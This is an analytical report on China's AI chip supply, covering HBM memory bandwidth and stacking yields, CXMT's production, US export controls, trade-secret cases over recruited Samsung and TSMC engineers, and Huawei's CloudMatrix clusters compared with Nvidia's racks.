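A model with 80 billion weights takes up 80 gigabytes at eight-bit precision. The Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT reads 4, so their limits are

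$$\text{950PR: } \frac{1{,}600}{80} = 20 \text{ tokens per second} \qquad \text{950DT: } \frac{4{,}000}{80} = 50 \text{ tokens per second}$$

The two versions have the same logic dies, so memory accounts for the whole difference. Nvidia's B300, at 8 terabytes a second, could reach 100. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises all three limits but leaves the ratios between them about the same.

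Serving several users in one pass raises the chip's total output, but the chip has to store intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation. If each conversation takes up 1 gigabyte, 16 of them fill the remaining memory on the smaller, 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. Each pass then reads all 96 gigabytes, and the chip generates a total of about 670 tokens a second for the 16 users. To serve more users, it would need more memory as well as faster memory.

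High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from half of the component cost of leading American AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

### How factories make HBM

A memory maker first makes DRAM wafers, much as it would for laptop memory. It then etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make the vertical connections. Next it glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down the back until the wafer is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper. After testing the dies and cutting them apart, it stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them.

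The stack sits on a base die, which passes data between the DRAM and the processor. Memory makers used to produce base dies themselves, but foundries such as TSMC make some of those for HBM4, the newest generation, according to TechInsights. Nvidia is designing its own base dies, which take over some memory control from the logic die, leaving it more room for arithmetic.

Some manufacturers melt all the solder joints in a stack together and then fill the gaps with resin. Others press each die into place on a sticky film. In both methods the thin dies can crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad die can ruin the stack. If each die goes on correctly 98 times in 100, the share of good stacks is

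$$0.98^{8} \approx 85\% \qquad 0.98^{12} \approx 78\% \qquad 0.98^{16} \approx 72\%$$

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) assumes that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM3 dies work before stacking and that 70 percent of its 8-high stacks survive. Only about a quarter of the dies on a wafer would end up in a working stack. For 70 percent of 8-high stacks to survive, each die must be added correctly about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, 59 percent of 12-high stacks and 49 percent of 16-high stacks would work. The true figures would probably be lower, because heat and warping get worse as stacks get taller.

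### SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

HBM has had six generations: HBM, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. The table shows how much a memory stack from each of the last four generations contributes to a chip. It also includes the 950DT's memory, which Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0.

| Memory | Chip | Stacks | Capacity per stack (GB) | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | Ascend 910C | 8 | 16 | 0.4 |
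| HBM3 | Nvidia H100 | 5 | 16 | 0.67 |
| HBM3E | Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 | 1 |
| HBM4 | Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 36 | 2.75 |
| HiZQ 2.0 | Ascend 950DT | 4 | 36 | 1 |

HBM3E was still the main HBM product in 2026. SK Hynix cited forecasts that it would make up about two-thirds of HBM shipments that year, with HBM4 gradually taking over. SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Counterpoint expects Samsung to keep gaining share as it ships more HBM4.

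Even these companies struggle with tall stacks. Wang and colleagues report cracked dies and heat problems in 12-high HBM4. HBM4 also launched late, and HBM3E prices fell while ordinary DRAM became much more expensive, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that HBM prices will rise sharply in 2027.

### CXMT and Qimonda's technology

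CXMT's technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. In 2015, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications for roughly €30 million. In 2019, it licensed many of them to CXMT. CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

The most valuable part was a design called the buried wordline. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge, and a transistor controls access to it. In Qimonda's design, the wire that switches the transistor lies in a trench below the surface, which made the cell a quarter smaller and reduced leakage. All three leading DRAM makers now use this design. Former Qimonda employees and Chinese engineers returning from foreign companies helped CXMT develop it further. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology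 to CXMT.

The city of Hefei set up CXMT in 2016 with Zhu Yiming, the founder of a Chinese chip design company, and paid for about 80 percent of the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, and few private investors would have waited that long. Wang and colleagues put its accumulated losses after that profit at 36.65 billion yuan, or about $5 billion.

By the second quarter of 2026 CXMT had 10 percent of world DRAM revenue, up from 4 percent a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Much of its recent revenue growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026 it shipped 11 percent more memory than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57 percent. Its factories have also grown, and Wang and colleagues expected them to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, close to Micron's 385,000 and about half of Samsung's 720,000.

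Very little of that capacity goes to HBM. DDR and LPDDR, the ordinary kinds of DRAM, brought in about 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025. They also earn more than HBM at current prices, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds over three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. When CXMT listed its shares, it planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on factories and research, but it did not mention HBM in its prospectus. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, because Chinese chip designers need it. The table gives their estimates.

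| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month | Share of its DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

This would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. Its share of working stacks would be smaller unless its yield caught up with SK Hynix's.

### From HBM3 samples to HBM3E

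Han and Li wrote in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei by late 2025. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce 8-high HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E, which customers would want for their 2027 chips. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. T-Head and Cambricon were testing the HBM3E and could put it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

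Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relayed a late October Reuters report with the first yield figures. Two people familiar with the matter said 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Four stacks at HBM3's standard speed, about 0.8 terabytes a second each, would give the 950DT 3.3 terabytes a second instead of the 4 that Huawei advertises. Huawei may still reach 4 with a custom design, which Wang and colleagues expect it and CXMT to use.

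Morgan Stanley was more optimistic in early December. It said CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40 percent, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026), an article in a South Korean business newspaper. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25 percent after final testing. If Morgan Stanley's figure leaves out the final test, the two estimates may be closer than they look. Nomura's estimate is safer to use for now because it falls within the range given to Reuters and measures the share of stacks that customers could use.

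A low yield is normal at this stage. 장 cites a Chinese report that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 percent when they began mass production of HBM3E in 2024. People in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. Going from 25 to 50 percent would double CXMT's output from the same number of wafers.

### How much HBM China made in 2026

SemiAnalysis's earlier projection for CXMT in 2026 was 2.2 million stacks, while AI Frontiers guessed about 7 million for all Chinese makers. The wafer estimates make the higher figure very hard to believe. If about 500 HBM dies fit on a wafer and a quarter of them end up in working 8-high stacks, each wafer makes

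$$\frac{500 \times 0.25}{8} \approx 16 \text{ stacks}$$

CXMT would need about 12,000 wafers a month to make 2.2 million stacks in a year. Making seven million would take about 37,000 wafers a month, more than Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to reach even by December.

Epoch AI's estimate is lower than both. Epoch AI expects 240,000 Ascend 950DTs to have Chinese HBM, which would take 960,000 stacks. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT would then supply about 1.1 million stacks for finished chips, plus those lost in packaging.

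Nobody has published a count of the stacks that CXMT delivered, but indirect evidence suggests the number is low. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Popa reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose, and Reuters' two sources said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise their output. 장 reported that CXMT also postponed the opening of its 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

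About 1 million stacks is therefore more plausible than 2.2 million, and even 1 million may be too high. HBM3E production started too late to supply many of the chips finished in 2026, so most of the stacks would have had to be HBM3, made with a process that was still unreliable in June. Downing adds that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying where it comes from. Outsiders can't tell how much of that memory is Chinese until someone takes a 950DT apart.

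### XMC and YMTC

XMC is a foundry in Wuhan with close ties to YMTC, which makes storage chips by joining two wafers face to face. This gives YMTC more experience with bonding than CXMT has, though it has less with DRAM. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, YMTC will probably concentrate on assembling HBM with local partners. YMTC began developing its own DRAM more than two years before that report and plans to use half of a new plant's capacity for DRAM.

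According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, both CXMT and the XMC and YMTC group could almost certainly reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027. CXMT's difficulties make 2027 more likely. Epoch AI says two smaller companies, JHICC and Swaysure, may also produce meaningful amounts by 2030.

### The American rule of December 2024

China could buy HBM freely until December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung rushed out about $1.4 billion worth that month, at around $200 a stack. A new Commerce Department rule then required a licence for any HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. HBM2E and every later generation exceed this limit. The rule also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they use American technology.

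The same rules added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software. Some of those tools etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM, so the rules restricted both the memory and China's means of making it. But the U.S. government did not blacklist CXMT, which could keep buying many tools that SMIC could not.

The rule on memory also has a gap. Companies can ship HBM to China inside some partly assembled modules, and buyers can remove the memory and put it into Chinese chips, according to Wang and colleagues. Popa reported that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the usual price.

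### Using slower memory

Huawei's other way around the shortage is the 950PR, whose memory is probably close to LPDDR. CXMT is good at making LPDDR. Its newest LPDDR transfers up to 10,667 megabits a second on each data line, matching the best phone memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

HBM is faster because it has many more data lines. A stack of HBM3 or HBM3E has 1,024, while an LPDDR package typically has 64 and can deliver only

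$$\frac{64 \times 10{,}667}{8} \approx 85{,}000 \text{ megabytes per second}$$

or 0.085 terabytes a second. At that speed, a chip would need 19 packages to match the 950PR's bandwidth and 47 to match the 950DT's. Finding room for 47 packages close to the logic dies would be very difficult. CXMT may have designed a special type of memory for the 950PR that needs fewer, Epoch AI suggests.

The 950PR generates tokens at 40 percent of the 950DT's speed, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 graphics card has the same four-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may be using it for prompts too. Using separate chips to process prompts and generate tokens makes sense even for a company with plenty of HBM.

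Huawei seems to be planning more chips of this kind. The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, will have only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, though Huawei has not said what memory the chip will use. If it uses something like LPDDR again, Huawei could keep raising its chip output faster than CXMT raises its HBM output, but most of the extra chips would be poorly suited to generating answers.

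### Advanced packaging

To package an AI chip, a factory places the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer, joins them with thousands of tiny solder bumps, fills the gaps with resin and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. Packaging limited production of American AI chips more than anything else in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its lines, and HBM became the main shortage, according to Epoch AI.

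Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to China for decades, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian grew large doing it. The work was mostly on ordinary chips, but it gave these companies trained staff and factories. Tongfu also works with CXMT on HBM. Packaging doesn't depend on the finest lithography, so the lack of EUV matters much less for packaging than for logic dies.

Chinese companies can also still import most of the machines they need. The table draws on Epoch AI's list and covers the tools for stacking dies. HBM makers use many of the same tools.

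| Step | Leading toolmakers | American export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco, Accretech | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
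| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls therefore affect the vertical connections more than the bonding. China's Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, so a later ban on foreign bonders might do less damage than it would have a few years earlier.

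About a quarter of Huawei's 910Cs still fail during packaging in China, and each failure can waste eight memory stacks. Raising the success rate from 75 to 95 percent would give Huawei 27 percent more chips from the same amount of HBM. The planned Ascend 970 will make this harder because it will need much more silicon in each package. TSMC is also making its packages larger, but it starts from a stronger position. By 2028, it plans packages with room for 14 times the area of the largest possible die, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

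### The memory gap in 2028

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM output to grow quickly enough to close much of the gap between Nvidia's supply and what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
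| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

The third row is the product of the first two. Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size, but its lead in total computing power only halves, because its chips will do much more arithmetic with each gigabyte. This result depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will have 256 gigabytes of HBM. Early reports said 1 terabyte, and later ones said Nvidia was considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory was scarce. With 1 terabyte, Nvidia would get much less computing power from each gigabyte and could make fewer chips from the same supply.

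By 2030 China could have 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026 if everything goes well. In that scenario, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Huawei could get more from its memory by pairing each gigabyte with more logic, as Nvidia does. But it would need many more dies from SMIC, and logic wafers could run short instead of HBM.

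## Hiring engineers from Taiwan and South Korea

CXMT uses many of the same machines as SK Hynix, yet only about a quarter of its newest HBM works, compared with about 70 percent of SK Hynix's. Much of the difference comes from experience. A DRAM wafer goes through about 600 steps, and each machine has its own settings for temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. Engineers find good settings by processing wafers, measuring the results and adjusting. A wafer can take two or three months to get through the factory.

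Small losses add up over that many steps. If each step in a 615-step process leaves 99.9 percent of the dies unharmed, only about half survive to the end. At 99.99 percent, nearly all do:

$$0.999^{615} \approx 54\% \qquad 0.9999^{615} \approx 94\%$$

An engineer who has fixed a similar process elsewhere knows which steps usually cause trouble and can save a new factory months of experiments.

Patents and manuals contain little of this knowledge. CXMT got both from Qimonda, the bankrupt German memory maker, but Wang and colleagues think the people it hired mattered more in the long run. One was Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. As a consultant, he could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's design choices to drop and how to mass-produce a memory cell that had worked only in the laboratory. Ping Er-xuan, a CXMT vice president, had worked at Micron, SanDisk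 and Applied Materials.

Hiring a rival's engineers is generally lawful, and they may use their skills and general knowledge in the new job. If they join a competitor sooner than their contract allows, the old employer can sue. Copying the old employer's recipes for a new employer is a crime in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan also punishes Chinese companies that operate there without permission, even if the engineers they recruit bring no secrets.

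### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and helped develop its FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in its chips at 16 nm and below, according to AppleInsider. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for the job of running all its research. In July 2011 he joined Samsung, which later beat TSMC to the 14 nm generation. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports that the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth considered Liang a big reason Samsung got there first.

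TSMC sued Liang, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The judges had seen evidence that Samsung's chips had become extremely similar to TSMC's. Liang did not risk prison because the case was civil. Samsung was already making 14 nm chips when the court ruled.

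SMIC made Liang co-chief executive in 2017. It began making 14 nm chips two years later and had reached 7 nm by 2023. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in three years, and that this would normally take a company ten years. Liang, who ended up staying at SMIC, was in a dispute with the board at the time and had reason to stress his own contribution.

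Two foundries in a row caught up quickly after hiring Liang, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But both also had the money and machines they needed. SMIC had bought its scanners and etching tools from the same foreign companies that supplied TSMC.

### Samsung's memory recipe at CXMT

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from South Korean trials over Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process, which cost 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) to develop. Prosecutors say former Samsung employees took its process recipe plan to CXMT. The plan lists every manufacturing step in order, with the machine and settings for each.

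Prosecutors say CXMT had a written schedule called Project Hefei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. CXMT's head of development, who had come from Samsung, led the project from about August 2016. The plan was to get Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

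CXMT's first recipe was poor. According to an account in the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, relayed by 채 (2026) in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, an engineer surnamed Park who had worked on the 18 nm process at Samsung copied details of it by hand onto 12 notebook pages before he left. In the same account, the team quickly completed a 615-step recipe after he joined CXMT and hardly changed the order of the steps again. Prosecutors told the appeal court that the recipe had only 536 steps before CXMT hired a specialist in ion implanters (machines that shoot charged atoms into the silicon), according to 이 (2026) in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. That specialist may have been Park.

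Most of the defendants say they didn't know anyone had stolen the recipe. They argue that the former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories, which would make the case much closer to ordinary hiring. One defendant, surnamed Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, first testified that engineers could reconstruct such a recipe from memory. On appeal, he said this was impossible and that he was "100 percent" sure the recipe was Samsung's.

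Jeon's testimony is weaker evidence than the photographs of Samsung's recipe that investigators found on a server in 2022 while working on a different leak. Jeon planned equipment purchases and said he had no experience below 40 nm, and confessing could shorten his sentence. He was certain because CXMT decided in 2018 to order a whole production line at once for 1.5 trillion won, a risk he thought no company would take without a proven recipe.

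A stolen recipe still leaves a lot of work to do. Fitting 615 steps into twelve pages means about 50 steps a page, which is enough room for the order and the main settings but not for how to fix a step that goes wrong. According to 채, CXMT succeeded in mass-producing 18 nm DRAM in 2023, five years later than Project Hefei had planned. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports testimony that the leak let CXMT skip years of research. The two accounts are compatible, since CXMT might have taken even longer without the leak.

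CXMT offered the Koreans at least twice their old salaries after tax. Prosecutors say three members of its second development team received 1.5 billion to 3 billion won each (roughly $1 million to $2 million) over four to six years, or three to five times what Samsung paid. CXMT could have hired more than 500 engineers at 3 billion won each for what Samsung spent on the process.

Prosecutors also estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. That looks too high, because it is more than CXMT's entire revenue that year, which Wang and colleagues put at about $3.3 billion. The estimate could be right only if competition from CXMT also forced Samsung to cut its prices.

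The table shows where the main cases stood at the latest report.

| Person | Accusation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon | Using Samsung's stolen recipe at CXMT | Convicted in April 2026; five years in prison after an appeal in October |
| Kim, CXMT's first head of development | Leaking Samsung's DRAM technology | Six years in prison on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
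| Yang and two others from the second development team | Taking part in the leak and the development work | Charged in October 2025 |
| Park | Copying Samsung's recipe by hand | Fugitive in China; Interpol has a notice out for him |

The Supreme Court objected that the lower court had failed to rule separately on obtaining, using and passing on the secrets, but it did not clear Kim. The High Court cut Jeon's seven-year sentence because he had not worked directly on development and had testified in related trials.

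Other Korean cases have less to do with AI chips. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026). In June 2026, another court upheld prison terms for researchers who had passed wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company (이데일리, *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형*, 2026).

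### Illegal recruitment in Taiwan

Chinese companies need a permit to operate in Taiwan, and many have tried to avoid applying for one. They register through shell companies in other countries or have people who aren't Chinese set up the business for them. Some offer salaries five to ten times the average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*.

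Taiwan's Investigation Bureau has raided such companies repeatedly.

| Raids | Companies | Locations searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| Summer 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The figures come from Reuters' *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Poaching Chip Talent* (2025), The Manila Times' *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* (2026) and BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026). They are counts of suspects, and few such suspects had reached court in the early years. Taipei Times (2022) reported that the bureau was investigating about 100 companies in April 2022 and that prosecutors had charged seven since the start of 2021.

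The bureau has completed 166 investigations of hidden Chinese ownership since 2020. According to Gear Live (2026), the news site Rest of World found court records for 36 of those cases, all of which ended in convictions. The true number is probably higher, because Taiwanese courts publish a case only after judgment. These convictions were for doing business without approval and don't show that anyone stole secrets. The bureau closed another 67 investigations into trade secrets and China over the same period.

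Of the 36 convicted companies, 33 did research or designed chips, so many of their recruits were probably designers. Designers would do less to raise the yield of a Chinese factory than process engineers from TSMC would.

SMIC is the most important suspect, though the claims against it remain accusations. In March 2025 the Taiwanese authorities accused it of illegally luring engineers (Blanchard, 2025, *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). heise's *Taiwan* adds that SMIC allegedly used a front company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like an ordinary foreign investment.

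### Laws on the movement of engineers

Taiwan toughened its laws in 2022 and raided ten Chinese companies immediately afterwards, according to Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching*. Its National Security Act now protects "national core key technologies", which include chipmaking processes below 14 nm, according to t.media.

Prosecutors indicted the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, as the first company accused of leaking these technologies. In July 2026 the Supreme Court finalized a ten-year sentence for Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, in the same case, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The court ordered the subsidiary to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3 million), according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. That month prosecutors charged another former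 TSMC employee with stealing core technology and trying to leak it to China.

South Korea has prosecuted the CXMT defendants under its industrial technology law. 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*, reported that 90 percent of South Koreans wanted tougher punishment. A revised espionage law, which took effect on 13 September 2026, sets a minimum of three years in prison for passing state secrets to any foreign country. The law previously covered only enemy states, which in practice meant North Korea.

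The new law still might not cover a case like CXMT's. 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*, points out that the law mentions neither foreign companies nor "national core technologies," which include Samsung's process. A bill before parliament would add both and raise the minimum sentence to ten years.

The United States went further in October 2022 by restricting even work that involves no secrets. Its rule requires "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country, to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. For DRAM, the limit is 18 nm, the same generation as the recipe in the Korean trials. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But the rule doesn't apply to Taiwanese or Korean engineers outside the United States who have neither an American passport nor a green card,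 so it didn't affect most of the recruitment in Taiwan and South Korea.

### How far hiring can replace machines

TSMC's former head of research couldn't save Wuhan Hongxin, which had one ASML scanner and no money.

The former ASML engineers working on the EUV prototype in Shenzhen have got further. Their knowledge presumably saved the team years but couldn't make up for the lack of good enough mirrors. An engineer who worked on the project after leaving ASML did not necessarily break a contract or steal anything.

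TSMC's newer engineers may also be less useful to SMIC than Liang was. They have learned to make the most advanced chips with EUV, and many of the settings they know won't work on a process that prints the same layers in several DUV passes. Korean memory engineers are a better match for CXMT, especially if they know how to stack HBM.

China is also short of experienced engineers. In March 2026, Lee Haiming of the foundry Chongqing Xinlian told the industry conference SEMICON China that AI demand was forcing Chinese foundries to expand faster and that keeping skilled staff remained a key constraint, Tom's Hardware reported. A foundry can solve its own shortage by hiring from another Chinese foundry, but this doesn't increase the number of experienced engineers in the country.

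As an upper limit on what better engineers could do with CXMT's existing machines, suppose they had raised its HBM yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent for the whole of 2026. The same wafers would have produced 2.8 times as many stacks, and Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM would rise to about 670,000. Those chips would have the computing power of about 340,000 H100s, or 1.5 percent of Nvidia's output that year instead of 0.5 percent. That would be a big improvement for Huawei, but closing the rest of the gap would require more wafers and faster chips, and therefore more and better machines.

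## Linking weaker chips into clusters and training models on them

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. TrendForce reported that Eric Xu said Huawei's individual chips may not match Nvidia's, but the company aims to beat Nvidia with clusters. One Huawei system already has a higher peak speed than the Nvidia rack it competes with, and Chinese companies have trained large language models on thousands of Huawei's chips. But Huawei's system needs more than twice as much electricity for the same arithmetic and uses many more chips, which are already scarce.

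### How chips share the work

The largest models don't fit on one chip. M4, which MiniMax (2026) released in December, has 2.74 trillion weights. At four-bit precision they take up 1,370 gigabytes, so a company needs at least 15 of the 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DTs, or five B300s, just to hold them.

Training takes thousands of chips, and engineers divide the work in several ways at once. They give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Within a group, they can put different layers of the model on different chips, so that data passes from one chip to the next. They can also split a single layer, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication and then combine the results. Many recent models contain sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Engineers can spread these experts over many chips.

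All of these methods require the chips to exchange data. Splitting a layer requires the most frequent exchanges, because the chips must combine their results in every layer. Groups with full copies of the model communicate less often but send more at a time. After each training step, they average the corrections they have calculated for every weight. For a model with 10 billion weights, the corrections total 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and each chip must send about 40 gigabytes to complete the average. That takes 0.04 seconds at the 900 gigabytes a second available inside Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but 0.4 seconds at the 100 gigabytes a second between racks.

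Chips can do some of this while they calculate, but they have to wait for the rest. Suppose that 1,000 chips need 10 seconds of arithmetic for each step and then wait 1 second for data. With 10,000 chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second, but the wait is still at least 1 second. The speed therefore rises by a factor of

$$\frac{10 + 1}{1 + 1} = 5.5$$

instead of 10. Huawei has to deal with this problem sooner than Nvidia because it needs more chips for the same amount of arithmetic.

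### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's GB200 rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 combines 384 Ascend 910Cs with 192 ordinary processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives about 300 petaFLOPS and 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 180 petaFLOPS for Nvidia's. Nvidia's rack draws about 145 kilowatts. The table adds memory bandwidth, calculated from 3.2 terabytes a second for each 910C and 8 for each Blackwell chip.

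| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Arithmetic per kW (petaFLOPS) | 0.54 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 times |
| Memory bandwidth per kW (TB/s) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 55% |

Nvidia's rack therefore does 2.3 times as much arithmetic per watt. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, in Tom's Hardware, attributes the same ratio to SemiAnalysis, but the subtitle of the original SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives 2.6. The higher ratio would be right if Nvidia's rack drew about 130 kilowatts instead of 145.

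CloudMatrix's 300 petaFLOPS works out at 0.78 petaFLOPS for each 910C, or 79 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed, which matches the 0.8 that Epoch AI's estimates imply. But 300 petaFLOPS is a peak that no real program reaches. If each 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, CloudMatrix is equivalent to 230 H100s. Nvidia's rack is equivalent to about 180 if it gets as close to its peak as an H100 does. Huawei's system would still be faster, but Nvidia's would be three times as efficient.

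Huawei's own paper on the system, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), is about running DeepSeek's models, so it is better evidence of the system's ability to answer questions with a model than to train one. One of Huawei's scientists said the company published the paper "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware.

The older manufacturing process explains much of the extra power use, and the network adds to it. Nvidia can connect 72 chips in one rack with copper cables, which need very little power. CloudMatrix's 16 racks are too far apart for copper at these speeds, so Huawei uses optical links. Each link has a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 14 transceivers per chip, or nearly 5,400 in all.

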